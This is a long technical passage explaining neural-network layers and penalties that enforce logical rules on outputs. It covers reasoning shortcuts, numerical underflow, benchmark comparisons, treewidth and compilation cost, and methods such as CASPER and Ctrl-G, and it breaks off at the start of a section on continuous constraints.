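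The error appears when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose an ambulance gets a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the network with the swapped concepts will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the car "always stops for pedestrians" doesn't guarantee that it stops for actual people, because the proof only covers the network's variable named "pedestrian".

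A pedestrian and a red light can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. Only "neither" means go, so the network must read it correctly to get the action right. The other three all mean stop, so the network can read each of them as any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings that always produce the correct action, and 26 of them misread at least one combination. If each combination led to a different action, only the correct reading would do so.

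*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as a set of sums that still hold when the digits 1 and 2 are swapped. More varied data can break a symmetry. In an example by Marconato and colleagues, a network learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 and still get 9. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

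Marconato and colleagues also describe ways to detect shortcuts. Before training, a tool called countrss can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows. If some concept labels exist, the builder can measure concept accuracy directly. Otherwise, the builder can train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. Disagreement between accurate networks reveals a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule one out. The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, which costs money. Extra rules can also help, but Song and Hoehndorf find that theirs help only when they resolve an ambiguity the task labels leave open.

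### Numerical underflow

The proof that forbidden outputs get probability zero assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round a product of many probabilities to zero if it is too small to represent. With 200 labels at 0.5 each, every assignment has a probability of about 6 × 10^(−61). Single precision, which neural networks commonly use, can't hold positive numbers below about 10^(−45). Even if the rule allows ten billion assignments, their total probability Z is only about 6 × 10^(−51), so the computer rounds it to zero as well and then divides zero by zero.

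Double precision reaches down to about 10^(−308), but values in large circuits can fall below even that. Bryant (2025), in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, computed weighted model counts for 100 benchmark formulas with their original weights. In double precision, 40 underflowed to zero and 5 overflowed to infinity. Rounding is a much smaller problem. Bryant proves that double precision keeps about eight correct digits for formulas with up to ten million variables, as long as no weight is negative and every value stays within range. The proof applies to circuits in which every sum splits on the value of one label.

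The usual remedy is to store logarithms, while Bryant instead gives each number a separate, much larger exponent. A common shortcut is to add a small constant such as 10^(−12) to every score to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but here that would break the guarantee. Each forbidden assignment would score 10^(−12), while all the allowed ones together would score 6 × 10^(−51), so almost all the probability would go to outputs that break the rule.

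### An acceptance checklist

1. Run the tests from the compilation stage, above all the comparison of the circuit with the original formula.
2. Run label sets that played no part in writing the rule through the circuit, and look at every failure.
3. If the rule depends on the input, look for inputs with no allowed output and decide what the system should do with them.
4. Give the network random weights, draw several thousand samples and MAP states, and test them with a rule checker that doesn't use the circuit. Even one violation is a bug, because the guarantee doesn't depend on training.
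5. Follow the code from the layer to the final answer, looking for thresholds, confidence cut-offs and later edits to single labels.
6. If the read-out is approximate, list all the assignments for a small version of the rule and count how often the program misses the best one.
7. Set all the network's scores to 0, then to 50, then to −50. Check each time that ln Z is finite, and compare the result with a run in higher precision.
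8. Stop training if the loss is infinite, negative or "not a number".
9. If the rule mentions concepts that the training data don't label, have people label them in a few hundred examples and measure the network's accuracy on those.

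## What the layer gains over a penalty in experiments

An SPL's outputs obey the rule by construction, so the open question is whether the layer is also more accurate than a network with a penalty. It might be, for two reasons. If the correct answers obey the rule, any output that breaks it is wrong, while an allowed replacement might be right. The layer may also choose better among the allowed outputs, because its circuit can represent dependence between labels.

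The penalty in these experiments is the semantic loss, which only handles logical rules. None of them tests a physics-informed loss.

### Paths and rankings

In 2022, Ahmed and colleagues compared four versions of the same small networks on two tasks that Xu and colleagues had used to test the semantic loss.

In the path task, the network receives a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its edges missing, plus a start and an end, and marks the edges of the shortest path between them. The dataset has 1,600 grids, with 960 for training and 320 for testing. In the ranking task, 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The network sees a person's order for six of them and predicts the order of the other four.

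The plain network predicts each label independently. The second version adds the semantic loss, and the third also adds an entropy term, which pushes the network to concentrate its probability on a few valid outputs. The fourth uses an SPL. Exact match is the percentage of test examples with every label right, and consistency is the percentage of outputs that obey the rule. Every correct answer is valid, so dividing exact match by consistency gives the share of valid outputs that are right.

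| Task | Network | Exact match | Consistency | Valid outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Plain | 5.6 | 7.0 | 80% |
| Path | Semantic loss | 28.5 | 75.2 | 38% |
| Path | Semantic loss and entropy | 30.1 | 91.6 | 33% |
| Path | SPL | 37.6 | 100 | 38% |
| Sushi | Plain | 1.0 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Sushi | Semantic loss | 15.0 | 69.8 | 21% |
| Sushi | Semantic loss and entropy | 18.2 | 96.0 | 19% |
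| Sushi | SPL | 20.8 | 100 | 21% |

The plain network performs very poorly on both tasks. It orders four kinds of sushi correctly 1.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a random valid order. The semantic loss alone accounts for about 70% of the improvement from the plain network to the SPL.

The last column is a fair comparison only between networks with similar consistency. The plain network's valid paths are right 80% of the time, probably because it finds valid paths only on the easiest grids. The entropy version's consistency is closer to the SPL's. If its invalid paths became valid and were right as often as its other paths, its exact match would rise from 30.1 to 32.9, still 4.7 points below the SPL. That gap probably comes from the SPL choosing better among valid paths.

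The test sets are small, though. The SPL's lead over the entropy version is about 24 grids out of 320, or two standard errors. On the sushi task it is 26 people out of 1,000, or 1.5 standard errors, which could be chance. The paper gives no spread across runs for these two tasks. It attributes the lead to the extra copies of sums in the circuit but, as with the label hierarchies, gives no result for a circuit without them.

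### Routes across a game map

The largest gain came on 12 × 12 maps from the game Warcraft II. Each square has a weight that depends on its terrain. ResNet-18, a standard image network, takes a picture of the map as input and predicts the route with the lowest total weight from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Ahmed and colleagues changed the benchmark by ruling out diagonal moves and by predicting edges instead of squares, since one set of squares can fit more than one route. The Hamming score in the table is the percentage of individual labels that are correct.

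| Network | Exact match | Consistency | Hamming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0 | 56.9 | 97.7 |
| Semantic loss | 59.4 | 61.2 | 97.7 |
| SPL | 78.2 | 100 | 96.3 |

Here the semantic loss added only about four points to exact match and to consistency. When the first two networks produced a valid route, it was right 97% of the time, so they failed mainly by not producing a route. If the SPL kept all of the plain network's correct answers, it also solved just over half of the maps on which the plain network failed to produce a route. The guarantee probably explains most of this gain, but the SPL also used a mixture of independent models, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

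The SPL has the lowest Hamming score even though its routes are better. A map of this size has 264 edges, and a route uses at least 22 of them. If a network leaves out one edge of the correct route, its output scores 99.6% but is not a route. If it returns a complete 22-edge route that shares half its edges with the correct one, the output has 11 extra edges and 11 missing ones, so it scores 91.7%.

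Leaving uncertain edges unmarked also raises the score, for the same reason that thresholding can favour an empty output. If three ways around a lake are about equally likely, separate sigmoids mark none of them. The SPL must output one, and a wrong path both includes extra edges and misses correct ones, but only the SPL can get such a map completely right.

Per-label accuracy is also misleading on the sushi task. Every valid ranking has 12 of its 16 labels off, so predicting every label off scores 75% without ever giving a valid ranking. The plain network scored 75.8% and the SPL 72.4%.

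Exact match can be too strict. Ahmed and colleagues report that when the SPL's route differed from the correct one, its total cost was usually very close to the correct route's. Such a route is almost as good for crossing the map, while a route with a gap is useless.

### Comparing two layers that both guarantee the rule

Comparing two methods that both guarantee consistent outputs helps separate the effect of expressiveness from that of the guarantee. Ahmed and colleagues compared the circuit layer with the 2020 layer by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, which raises each class's score to at least the highest score among its subclasses. They used 12 datasets with label hierarchies: eight about gene function, two of medical images, one of microscopic algae and one of text. Both methods were 100% consistent on every dataset.

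Over ten runs, the SPL had a better exact match on 11 of the 12 datasets and was level on the other.

| Dataset | 2020 layer | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Algae | 48.2 | 58.7 |
| Medical images, first set | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| Medical images, second set | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| Text | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Gene function, largest gain | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Gene function, smallest gain | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Neither method ever breaks the rule, so the guarantee can't explain these gaps. The natural explanation is label correlations, which the SPL can represent, whereas the older layer scores each label separately.

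But the two methods also differ in how they train and how they produce an answer. The SPL maximises the probability of the complete correct assignment and returns the most probable assignment, which is close to what exact match measures. The older layer works label by label, and it had the higher Hamming score on 11 of the 12 datasets, by less than one point each time. An SPL with a single independent model would show how much of the gain comes only from the loss and the way the answer is chosen, but the paper doesn't include one.

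### The same circuit as a penalty and as a layer

Lazzari and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They generated a random ontology with ten mutually exclusive classes and five relations, compiled it once, and used the circuit for both a semantic loss and an SPL. The network has to recover the classes and relations from a noisy description of two individuals and the relations between them. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and were trained on 1,000 examples. The four datasets differ in their kind of noise. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, with ranges across three weights for the semantic loss.

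| Noise | Plain, exact match | Semantic loss, exact match | SPL, exact match | Semantic loss, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal size | 13.4 | 13.2–13.6 | 21.9 | 97.8–99.3 |
| Independent, varying size | 30.6 | 30.6–31.1 | 50.0 | 97.9–98.5 |
| Correlated | 6.1 | 6.1–6.3 | 25.6 | 99.8–100 |
| Correlated, well-separated groups | 16.4 | 14.8–15.2 | 29.1 | 99.2–99.8 |

The semantic loss made nearly every output valid but left exact match about the same or slightly lower. The SPL raised exact match by 8 to 19 points. Its guarantee of validity could correct only the roughly 2% of outputs that were still invalid, so most of the gain must come from something else.

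One likely reason is that a network can lower its semantic loss by switching labels off when its predictions are uncertain. The ontology only contains exclusions and limits on what a relation can connect, so an output with no classes and no relations satisfies it. With correlated noise, recall (the share of true labels a network finds) was about 24% for the semantic loss and 52% for the SPL, which fits this explanation.

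DeepProbLog, a programming language that passes network predictions through logical rules, shows even more clearly that valid outputs can be inaccurate. Its outputs were at least 99.8% consistent on all four datasets, but only 2% to 5% were exactly right, fewer than with the plain network. Lazzari and colleagues had to write the DeepProbLog program themselves and note that translating an ontology into it isn't trivial, so a different program may give better results.

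The plain network and the semantic loss both use a separate sigmoid for each of the ten classes, although the classes are mutually exclusive. A softmax would enforce this without a circuit and might close part of the gap. The consistency figures also contain an apparent error. With correlated noise, the plain network is exactly right on 6.1% of examples but consistent on only 0.7%, which is impossible if the correct labels obey the ontology. The exact-match results don't depend on the consistency figures, but the explanation of where the gain comes from does.

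In a second test, the network was given the classes of both individuals and only had to predict the relations. The plain network's outputs were 69% to 89% consistent, and the semantic loss changed this by less than one point. The SPL raised exact match by 6 to 9 points on three datasets. On the fourth, where the plain network was already the most consistent, exact match was 46.2 with the SPL and 46.9 with the plain network.

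### Eighteen tasks at once

The broadest comparison, by Bortolotti and colleagues, covered 18 tasks. They also trained an SPL and a semantic loss from the same compiled circuits, with the same underlying networks and five runs each. With rules from experts, the two methods' F1 scores were within 0.02 of each other on 11 tasks. The SPL was ahead on four and behind on three. The table shows six of those seven tasks.

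| Task | Plain F1 | Semantic loss F1 | SPL F1 | Plain consistency | Semantic loss consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying digits, answer in binary | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 99% | 99% |
| Sushi ranking | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 6% | 88% |
| Warcraft routes | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 86% | 91% |
| Driving videos | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 65% | 81% |
| Sudoku | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 11% | 23% |
| Images in 100 classes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 63% | 70% |

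The digit task is the clearest case of a gain that doesn't come from the guarantee, because the plain network's outputs were already 99% consistent. The Sudoku gap is about the size of the variation between runs. On the image task, the SPL did worse than the semantic loss, with a precision of 0.32 against 0.64, possibly because the SPL has to return a complete allowed answer for every picture, while separate sigmoids can leave out doubtful labels.

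The comparison slightly favours the SPL, because Bortolotti and colleagues tuned the width of its last layers for each task but gave the semantic loss a weight of 1 in every task. A tuned weight might have done better, as with the penalties for the heat equation.

Methods with similar F1 can also differ greatly in usefulness. On a task about coloured shapes, the semantic loss had an F1 of 0.72 and the SPL 0.70, but only 21% of the semantic loss's outputs obeyed the rule. That rate is fine if the application uses the labels one at a time, but if it needs the whole output to be valid, about four out of five of those outputs are unusable.

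On many of the 18 tasks there was little to gain, because the plain network already had an F1 above 0.9. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) tests when a rule helps by comparing a version of DeepProbLog with the same network without the rule, on generated tasks of varying difficulty. The rule helped most when it was moderately restrictive and the network was small. The comparison did not include a penalty, so it bears only on whether to use the rule, not on how to enforce it.

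### When the rule is wrong

The semantic loss can outperform the SPL when the rule contains mistakes. Bortolotti and colleagues also gave language models vaguer descriptions of the tasks, and about half of the usable formulas they returned were wrong. For images in ten classes, one formula excluded some correct outputs and allowed some incorrect ones. With this formula, the SPL's F1 was 0.32, down from 0.87 with the expert's rule. The semantic loss had an F1 of 0.67, and the plain network 0.87. For the driving videos, with another wrong formula, the SPL's F1 was 0.03 and none of its outputs obeyed the real rules. With the semantic loss, F1 was 0.25 and 38% of outputs obeyed them.

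The semantic loss holds up better because the labelled examples can outweigh a wrong rule. But the conflict between them can still do harm, and the network may satisfy neither. In another task about coloured shapes, using the formula mentioned earlier that allowed only 2% of the valid outputs as a penalty cut the network's consistency with the true rule from 66% to 42%. With that formula, the SPL had a lower F1, at 0.70 against 0.75, but all its outputs were valid.

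## Compilation cost, running time and what to do when circuits grow too large

A program compiles the rule into a circuit once. The layer then evaluates the circuit and its gradients on every training batch and finds the most probable assignment for every prediction. The running time of these two repeated steps depends on the circuit's size, which is determined more by how the labels depend on one another than by how many there are.

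### What each stage costs

Ahmed (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes the SPL work, times each stage separately. All times are in seconds.

| Rule | Compiling, once | Loss, per batch | Most probable output, per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hierarchy | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Medical images, first set | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Algae hierarchy | 8 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gene function, slowest to run | 68 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
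| Warcraft routes | 457 | 14.11 | 15.59 |

The hierarchies ran in batches of 128, so even the slowest took about 3 milliseconds per example in training and 6 at prediction. The Warcraft circuit took under eight minutes to compile, about as long as 32 training batches, so in longer runs the total batch time exceeds the compilation time.

The exact semantic loss took 16.30 seconds per batch on the Warcraft rule, slightly longer than the SPL's loss, so the exact penalty saves no training time compared with the layer. The SPL takes extra time at prediction, when it has to search its circuit for every batch.

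Ahmed and colleagues do not state the batch size for Warcraft. They took their training settings from *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019), which introduced the benchmark. If the batches also held 128 maps, computing the loss took 0.11 seconds per map, and one pass through 10,000 training maps took about 19 minutes.

The 10^43 label combinations mentioned earlier for this experiment come from 2^144, which assumes one yes/no label for each square of the map. But the network predicts the map's 264 edges, so there are 2^264 combinations, or about 3 × 10^79.

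The count of 10^10 valid paths depends on the 28-step limit. Without that limit, about 1.8 × 10^29 routes connect the two corners without revisiting a square. Ahmed and colleagues also give 10^10 as the size of the compiled circuit, probably repeating the path count by mistake, since they say elsewhere that compiling avoids a circuit of that size.

### Why exact counting is hard

If a network gives every label a probability of 0.5, all assignments are equally likely, so Z is the fraction of assignments that the rule allows. For cat, dog and animal it is 5/8. Computing Z exactly for any rule is therefore #P-hard, because it would also count the solutions of any logical formula.

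Counting the outputs that a rule allows can be hard even when finding one is trivial. For example, a rule might list pairs of medicines that a doctor must never prescribe together. Prescribing nothing always obeys the rule, but no known method quickly counts the allowed combinations for every possible list of pairs.

Compilation moves the difficulty of counting into building the circuit, because counting with a finished circuit is fast. A compiler that always produced small circuits quickly could be used to solve a #P-hard problem quickly.

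### Treewidth

Some lists of forbidden pairs are easy to handle. If there are four medicines, A, B, C and D, and the forbidden pairs are A–B, B–C and C–D, we can go through the medicines in order and keep only two counts, the number of allowed combinations so far that leave out the latest medicine and the number that include it.

| Medicine reached | Combinations without it | Combinations with it |
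|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 3 |

Each "without" entry is the sum of the two entries in the previous row, and each "with" entry equals the previous "without" entry. In total, 5 + 3 = 8 of the 16 combinations are allowed. A chain of 40 medicines would need only 40 rows, although it has about a trillion combinations.

If we also forbid D–A, the pairs form a ring. When we reach D, we must know whether A is included, so we need a separate count for each combination of A and the latest medicine. This doubles each row of the table from two numbers to four.

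Treewidth measures how many labels a program has to keep track of in this way. It is defined using a graph with a dot for each label and a line between any two labels that share a clause, which Konathala and colleagues call the interaction graph. We remove the labels one at a time. Before removing each label, we count its remaining neighbours and draw a line between every pair of them. The largest count is the width of that removal order, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any order.

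In the ring, D has two neighbours, A and C, which are joined when D is removed first. C then has two neighbours when it is removed, and B has one, so the width is 2. No other order gives a smaller width. The row of medicines has treewidth 1. A square grid of n × n labels has treewidth n, and a set of n labels in which every pair shares a clause has treewidth n − 1.

With yes/no labels, the table can double for each extra unit of width, so it can have up to 4,096 entries at width 12 and about a billion at width 30. This is why going from a 12 × 12 grid to a 30 × 30 grid can enlarge the table far more than the number of squares suggests.

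In a hierarchy with one "animal" label and 100 kinds of animal, each kind shares a clause only with "animal". The treewidth is 1 because we can remove the kinds first, when each has only one neighbour. Removing "animal" first would give a width of 100. Ahmed and colleagues compiled hierarchies of up to 499 labels into circuits of about 108 kilobytes. A 9 × 9 Sudoku has only 81 cells, but each cell must differ from 20 others, and *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that no existing exact compiler can handle the board in reasonable time.

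Ahmed notes that finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so PySDD and other compilers rely on search heuristics.

A large treewidth doesn't always mean a large circuit. Suppose the rule is that exactly five of 100 labels are on. The rule connects every label to every other, so the treewidth is 99, and about 75 million assignments are allowed. But a program that goes through the labels in order only has to store how many are on so far, from 0 to 5, so it needs only about 600 partial totals across all the labels.

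### Reading a timeout

Konathala and colleagues also ran an SPL on 12 × 12 Warcraft maps, where it exceeded their limit of five seconds per training example. It exceeded the same limit on sums of 16 or more handwritten digits, although on sums of two digits it needed only 4.1 seconds for a full pass through 5,000 training examples.

The limit of five seconds per map is generous, since a pass through 10,000 maps at that speed takes 14 hours. The 14-second batches of Ahmed and colleagues would have met it if each batch held at least three maps, so the two studies seem to disagree about how fast the same layer runs on the same size of grid.

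The two studies gave the layer different rules. Ahmed and colleagues used one label per edge, allowed at most 28 steps, and built the circuit with the path library Graphillion. Konathala and colleagues described a walk that is on one square at each of 144 moments and must move to a neighbouring square each time. The walk may revisit squares, and a program removes the loops at the end. For the SPL, they used one yes/no variable for every legal move at every moment, which gives about 30,000 variables instead of 264.

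The walk rule has a simple structure, though it looks bigger. Each position depends only on the one before, so the positions form a row, like the first four medicines. A program that adds up probabilities along this row has at most 264 moves to consider at each step, or fewer than 40,000 in total. DeepSoftLog, one of the approximate methods in the same comparison, did something very similar, but passed the best score along the row instead of the sum. Its training took about 0.06 seconds per map.

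Sums of digits have the same structure. For 16 digits, a program that keeps a running total needs about 11,000 multiplications, instead of listing 10^16 combinations. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* describes the equivalent trick for adding long numbers, where extra variables for the carries split the rule into small parts.

The timeouts are probably due more to the yes/no encoding and the general-purpose compiler than to circuits themselves. They still show that writing down a formula and giving it to a compiler can fail. The successful Warcraft run needed a specialist tool and a length limit that can exclude the right answer. Konathala and colleagues say an advantage of their own method is that it avoids such problem-specific work, though they too split the problem by carries when adding long numbers.

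### Enforcing the rule one variable at a time

CASPER, the layer that Konathala and colleagues propose, avoids counting. It fixes an order for the variables and prepares the rule once, working backwards from the last variable. At each step, it finds combinations of clauses that would leave the current variable with no legal value and turns each combination into a new clause about earlier variables.

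The contradictory penguin rules from earlier show how this works, with the variables in the order penguin, bird, flies.

1. A bird must fly and a penguin must not, so something that is both leaves "flies" with no legal value. The program adds the clause "not penguin, or not bird".
2. A penguin must be a bird, but the new clause forbids it, so "bird" has no legal value for a penguin. The program adds the clause "not penguin".

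At prediction time, the program goes forward through the variables in order. It starts with "penguin", finds that only "no" is legal, and moves to the next variable. The added clauses guarantee that every variable it reaches has at least one legal value.

For each variable, the program picks the most probable legal value, then uses the projection described at the start to adjust the probabilities so that this value has the highest one. The projection uses a shortcut formula that can change the probabilities more than necessary, but Konathala and colleagues prove that the shortcut never affects which value ends up most probable.

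This procedure is greedy, so the order can change the answer. In the photograph example, cat has a probability of 0.8, dog 0.3 and animal 0.4. If cat comes first, the program accepts it, rejects dog, and must then turn animal on. If animal comes first, the program turns it off, which forces cat off as well. Both answers obey the rule, but before the rule is applied, the first has a probability of 0.224 and the second 0.084. An SPL with an independent q returns the first answer regardless of the order.

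CASPER also doesn't provide a distribution over whole outputs. Its preparation step records only whether a legal value exists, whereas a circuit records a total probability, so CASPER can't compute Z or the exact probability of a complete output.

Preparing the rule can still take exponential time. In the worst case, the time grows as k^(w+1), where k is the largest number of values a variable can take and w is the width of the chosen order. Preparation also determines whether the rule has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem, so no method can prepare every rule quickly unless P = NP. The Warcraft walk can be prepared quickly because it has width 1.

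Sudoku's rules are much more interdependent, and Konathala and colleagues applied the layer separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. The proof for a single fully compiled rule therefore doesn't automatically cover the whole board. The layer still got 66% of boards right, against 25% for the best competitor. After a conventional solver repaired the boards, the gap narrowed to 84.7% against 81.0%.

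### What CASPER achieves, and when it has to be present

The Warcraft experiment includes versions of CASPER that apply the layer only in training or only at prediction. A route counts as optimal if its total cost is the lowest possible. The table gives percentages.

| Method | 12 × 12, valid | 12 × 12, optimal | 30 × 30, valid | 30 × 30, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
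| CASPER in training only | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| CASPER at prediction only | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER in both | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

Almost all the benefit comes from applying the layer at prediction. Training with it as well adds 0.4 points on the small maps and 0.6 on the large ones, which is within the variation between runs. Someone with a trained network could therefore add the layer without retraining and lose very little. Using the layer only in training doesn't help on the small maps, as we'd expect if the network learns to rely on the correction.

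Training through the layer may add so little partly because the layer keeps information from reaching the network. When the layer moves yellow and red to nearly the same probability, both results depend only on the average of the two, so the loss doesn't indicate which of them the network should raise. Konathala and colleagues compensate by penalizing the distance between the network's output and the corrected one. Without that penalty, the share of optimal routes on the small maps fell from 78.7% to 77.5%.

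On the small maps, CASPER scored 73.9% on exact matches, the measure used earlier for the SPL, which scored 78.2%. The two results come from different encodings and training settings, so they don't show which layer is more accurate.

Outputs that are guaranteed to be valid can still be wrong or suboptimal. In the 30 × 30 results, every route is valid but seven out of eight are not optimal, though about 40% are at most a tenth worse than the best route. CASPER's sums of 1,024 digits always agree with the digits it reports, but they are correct only 2.4% of the time. Even a classifier that gets 99.5% of digits right would read all 1,024 correctly only 0.6% of the time.

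CASPER took 11.8 seconds for a pass through the training maps on the small grid and 80.8 seconds on the large one. CCN+, an older layer that also guarantees the rule by forcing each score into an allowed range, took 203 seconds on the small grid and couldn't run on the large one.

Konathala and colleagues left out another option for shortest paths because it changes what the network learns. In *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, the network predicts the cost of crossing each square, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, returns the path with the lowest total cost, so every output is a valid path. To train the network, the program shifts the predicted costs in the direction of the loss gradient, runs the solver again, and uses the difference between the two paths as a gradient. This works on grids of up to 30 × 30 squares. If a fast solver already exists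 for the problem, it is probably a better choice than a circuit or CASPER, unless the application needs probabilities.

### Compiling only part of the rule

When the full circuit is too large, a compiler can stop early and keep the partial circuit. This circuit covers only some of the allowed assignments, so it gives a lower bound on Z. In AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen warn that such a circuit can estimate Z well and still have gradients that point in the wrong direction.

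As an extreme case with the running rule, suppose the compiler has finished only the branch without an animal. For the photograph, the lower bound is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.084. Its slope with respect to the animal probability is −0.14, while the true slope is +0.86. A network trained on this bound would learn to switch "animal" off, whereas training on the full rule would mostly teach it to switch "animal" on.

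To fix this, they build a second circuit from the forbidden assignments that the compiler has already found. Suppose it has found the forbidden assignment "cat, not animal", which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Z is then at most 0.52, and this upper bound has a slope of +0.8. The true Z of 0.484 lies between the lower and upper bounds, and their slopes average +0.33, which has the right sign.

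Dierckx and colleagues report that the second circuit takes almost no extra time to build, and that using both bounds gives more stable gradients than either alone. A single bound sometimes generalised better, but its results varied much more. They tested the bounds on Bayesian networks, which are probability models with explicit links between variables, so the benefit for neural networks has yet to be shown. The bounds can be loose if the compiler stops too early.

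### Approximating the sums and products

*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* groups other approximations by the stage of compilation where they are made. A compiler usually starts with one small circuit per clause or group of clauses and multiplies them together. It can approximate the small circuits, approximate their products, or stop multiplying and treat the remaining circuits as independent.

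The most common choice is to treat the separate circuits as independent. With one circuit per clause, this is the same as product logic, which gave 0.426 for the running rule instead of 0.484. The Semantic Strengthening method reduces the error by compiling the most strongly related clauses together, as far as a budget allows, and assuming independence only between the resulting groups.

The other two shortcuts can use tensor trains. A tensor train stores a huge table of scores as a row of small matrices, with one matrix for each value of each variable. To look up an assignment's score, the program multiplies the matrices for the assigned values. Multiplying two tables multiplies the widths of their matrices, so two tables of width 10 give one of width 100. The program therefore has to compress the result repeatedly. On six tasks involving Sudoku, arithmetic and scenes, these pipelines gave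 estimates of Z that were orders of magnitude more accurate than those from earlier approximations. The better estimates also improved learning when the clauses were closely linked.

A modest error in Z does limited harm to a training penalty, but a layer enforces the rules only if forbidden assignments still score exactly zero.

| Shortcut | Can a forbidden output get through? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
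| Keep only some of the allowed assignments | No | Some correct outputs become impossible |
| Drop clauses, or exclude only the violations found so far | Yes | The layer enforces a looser rule |
| Compress the circuit with small errors | Yes | Forbidden outputs get small scores, sometimes negative |
| Choose variables one at a time, as CASPER does | No | The answer may not be the most probable one |

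Only the options in the first and last rows keep the guarantee. The first also causes a problem in training, because a correct label set outside the compiled part has an infinite loss.

With any of the other shortcuts, a builder can still test each prediction against the original formula, because checking one assignment is fast even when counting all the satisfying ones is slow. If the check fails, the program can refuse to answer or return a safe default. This guarantees that the system never outputs a prediction that violates the formula, but not that it always has an answer.

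### Rules for generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the earlier ones. There is therefore no fixed list of label probabilities to feed into a circuit, so the methods above don't work even for simple rules. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 still to come, there are about 10^94 possible continuations to sum over.

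Ahmed's thesis includes a penalty for this case, called the pseudo-semantic loss. The program samples a sentence from the model and scores every sentence that differs from it in one token. This gives a probability for each token given the rest of the sentence, and the program feeds these probabilities into the constraint circuit as if they were independent. The result is accurate only near the sampled sentence. Ahmed used the method to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce less toxic text, with a rule against a list of offensive words. Because the method is a penalty, the model can still use those words.

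Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts while the model is writing. Suppose the rule is that the text must contain the word "rope". By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of the next token is proportional to:

p(token | text so far) × p(the rule will hold | text so far, token)

The language model supplies the first factor but can't compute the second. Ctrl-G gets it from a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model trained to imitate the language model's text. A hidden Markov model moves through a sequence of hidden states, and each token depends only on the current state. The states again form a row, with treewidth 1, so a program can add up the probabilities of all the continuations exactly.

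A small automaton represents the rule. It reads one token at a time, and its state records how much of the rule the text has satisfied so far. Here is an invented example with three possible next tokens.

| Next token | Language model | Chance that "rope" appears | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| rope | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

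"Rope" becomes four times as likely, but the model can still write "the" and use "rope" later. A simpler filter that blocks only tokens that break the rule outright would do nothing until the last position, then force in "rope" regardless of the words before it.

The hidden Markov model only roughly approximates the language model, but the guarantee that the output satisfies the rule doesn't depend on how good the approximation is. The automaton tracks the rule exactly, so any token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy within the length limit has its probability multiplied by zero. Errors in the approximation affect which valid text is generated, and so how natural it reads.

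The program stores one number for each combination of remaining position, automaton state and hidden state. With 50 positions, 10 automaton states and 4,096 hidden states, that is about two million numbers. The table grows in proportion to the automaton, so if a rule has to track many things at once, the table can become too large, as a tangled circuit can. Requiring 20 different words in any order takes an automaton with 2^20 states, about a million, because it must record which words have already appeared.

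## Physical laws and continuous quantities

When the outputs are positions, flow rates or temperatures, Z is an integral instead of a sum, and the circuits described so far cannot compute it exactly.

### From a sum to an integral

For real-valued outputs, a network can predict a probability density, whose integral over a region is the probability of that region. Computing Z in this setting is called weighted model integration.

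The square with a triangle cut out of it, mentioned at the start, is a small example. Both coordinates, y1 and y2, run from −1 to 1, and the triangle has its corners at (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). A point is allowed if it lies in the square and at least one of these holds:

y2 < −0.5, or y2 > 2·y1 + 0.5, or y2 > −2·y1 + 0.5

The square has an area of 4, so if the network spreads its probability evenly, the density is 1/4 everywhere in the square. The triangle has an area of 0.5, so Z = (4 − 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

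Each inequality could be given its own Boolean variable and the formula compiled as before. The circuit would represent the logic correctly but could not compute Z, because the first two inequalities both depend on y2, so its products would not be decomposable. Using y1 and y2 as the circuit's variables doesn't help either, because each product would then describe a rectangle, and a finite number of rectangles can only approximate the triangle's slanted sides with a staircase.

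### How the probabilistic algebraic layer works

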